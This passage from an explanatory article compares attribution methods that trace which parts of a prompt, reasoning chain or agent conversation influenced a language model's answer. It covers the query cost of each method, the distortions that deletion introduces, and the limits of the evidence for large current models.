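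High R² on random masks doesn't guarantee accuracy near the original prompt. A random mask of a 1,000-word text almost always keeps between 450 and 550 words, so R² measures how well the explanation predicts the model's response to text with about half its words missing. Both papers also test the effect of removing the most influential features from the intact input, which is closer to what most users want to know.

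### The cost for a prompt of 1,000 words

Suppose the prompt has 1,000 words, all different, in 50 sentences.

| Method | Features | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one at a time | 50 sentences | 50 |
| ContextCite | 50 sentences | 32 to 256 |
| ProxySPEX | 50 sentences | About 560 to 2,300 |
| Deleting one at a time | 1,000 words | 1,000 |
| LIME, default setting | 1,000 words | 5,000 |
| ProxySPEX | 1,000 words | About 20,000 to 80,000 |
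| SPEX | 1,000 words | About 38,000 |

ProxySPEX's advantage is a higher R² for a given number of queries, which the formulas don't show. SPEX replaces missing words with a placeholder, so the model would process about 38 million words and placeholders to explain one answer. With ContextCite and 64 deletions, it would process about 32,000 words. For most users, it makes sense to start with sentences and examine individual words only in the few that matter.

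Smaller models can reduce the computation further, but *AttriBoT* (2024) reports that attributions from a smaller stand-in model are less faithful to the original. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) trains a separate model on prompts and responses to produce explanations without querying the language model. These explanations are reliable only to the extent that the separate model imitates the language model accurately.

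### What deletion changes

Deleting words from a text can create an off-manifold input, such as a sentence without a verb. It can also create a fluent sentence with a different meaning. Removing "not" from "refunds are not available" reverses the claim, so the change in output measures the effect of the opposite claim rather than the effect of missing information.

Irrelevant text can affect a model. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) compares how three open models, with 27 to 32 billion parameters, solve mathematics problems with and without unrelated material in the prompt. The amount of reasoning differed significantly. In the traces inspected, Qwen3-32B briefly dismissed the unrelated material before continuing. A passage can therefore get a non-zero attribution because its presence changes how long the model reasons, even though the model does not use its content.

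Language models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Calculating the probability of a fixed answer avoids this variation, but it makes the explanation depend on one wording. If a deletion makes the model write "New York" instead of "New York City", the probability of the original answer falls sharply although the meaning is the same. Generating new answers solves that problem but requires many queries. Estimating the share of "yes" answers to within 5 percentage points takes about 740 queries for each deletion, so 32 deletions would require nearly 24,000.

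### Chains of reasoning and tool use

Many current models write out many reasoning steps before answering. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) objects that deleting one segment at a time can understate a segment's importance. Suppose a model calculates that 12 tickets at £4 cost £48, adds a £2 fee and answers £50. Deleting the first step hardly lowers the probability of the answer, because "£48 + £2" is still there.

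One response is to explain every step as well as the answer. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) delete each sentence of the question and each reasoning step in turn, and record how the log-probability of every later step changes. They then fit a weighted sum to these changes, which gives a table of how much each step influenced each later one. In the ticket example, the table would connect the first step to the second and the second to the answer. A question of 5 sentences with 100 reasoning steps needs only about 105 passes through the model.

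Wei and colleagues tested this method, AttriCoT, on four open reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and five datasets. On school mathematics problems, it scored up to 15 to 30 per cent better at predicting the effect of deletions than Thought Anchors, an earlier method that also masks one sentence at a time. The results apply only to the reasoning the model wrote. If the first step had been missing from the start, the model might have reached £50 another way, and testing that requires generating the rest of the reasoning many times.

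The problem is greater for agents, models that call tools and act over many turns. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline agent that promised a customer a full refund from their travel insurance. The promise depended on the health reason the customer had given and on an insurance record the agent had looked up much earlier. Ordinary attribution gave the highest score to the latest tool result, which confirmed the cancellation but contained nothing about insurance.

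The method applies attribution repeatedly. It finds the earlier messages that most influenced the promise, then explains each of those in the same way, until it reaches something the user or the system supplied. When it reaches a tool's result, it continues from the message that called the tool. On 3,970 statements from 685 conversations, ordinary attribution found 11 to 38 per cent of the original sources, depending on the model, and the repeated version found 82 to 94 per cent.

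Language models produced the reference answers for this test, and the researchers reviewed only a sample. The answers also record where information came from but don't show whether the agent would have acted differently without it. The method can use ContextCite at each stage, but it got its strongest results using attention weights, so it isn't strictly model-agnostic. It can still trace a closed model's conversations by having an open model read the transcript.

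A single action can also raise several questions. If an agent pays an invoice, one person may ask why it chose that payee and another why it chose that amount. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) therefore specifies the question first. The correct source is then the earliest step that committed the agent to the aspect of the action being asked about, such as the payee.

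### Evidence on current models

The evidence for these methods comes mostly from models much smaller than the leading ones of 2026. ContextCite's tests and the main language-model tests of SPEX and ProxySPEX used models with at most 8 billion parameters. The trolley puzzle is a single example on an older commercial model. Nguyen's 29 per cent figure comes from answers of at most 16 tokens, produced by a model with 7 billion parameters, only about 1 billion of them active at a time.

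Tang and colleagues come closest to explaining a commercial agent, since many of their conversations came from GPT-4.1. But they calculated the attributions with open models of up to 8 billion parameters, so the attributions describe how those models process the transcript. The methods ranked in the same order when the open models had generated the text themselves, which is some evidence that the approach carries over. Tang and colleagues used the newest model in the study, GPT-6.1-Sol, only to help prepare the reference answers.

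ContextCite needs few queries because only a few sources affect most answers, and SPEX needs few because only a few interactions are large. Either assumption may fail for a frontier model that combines evidence from hundreds of documents. Anyone with access to the model's token probabilities can test both assumptions by checking the surrogate's predictions on new deletions, including some that leave most of the prompt intact.
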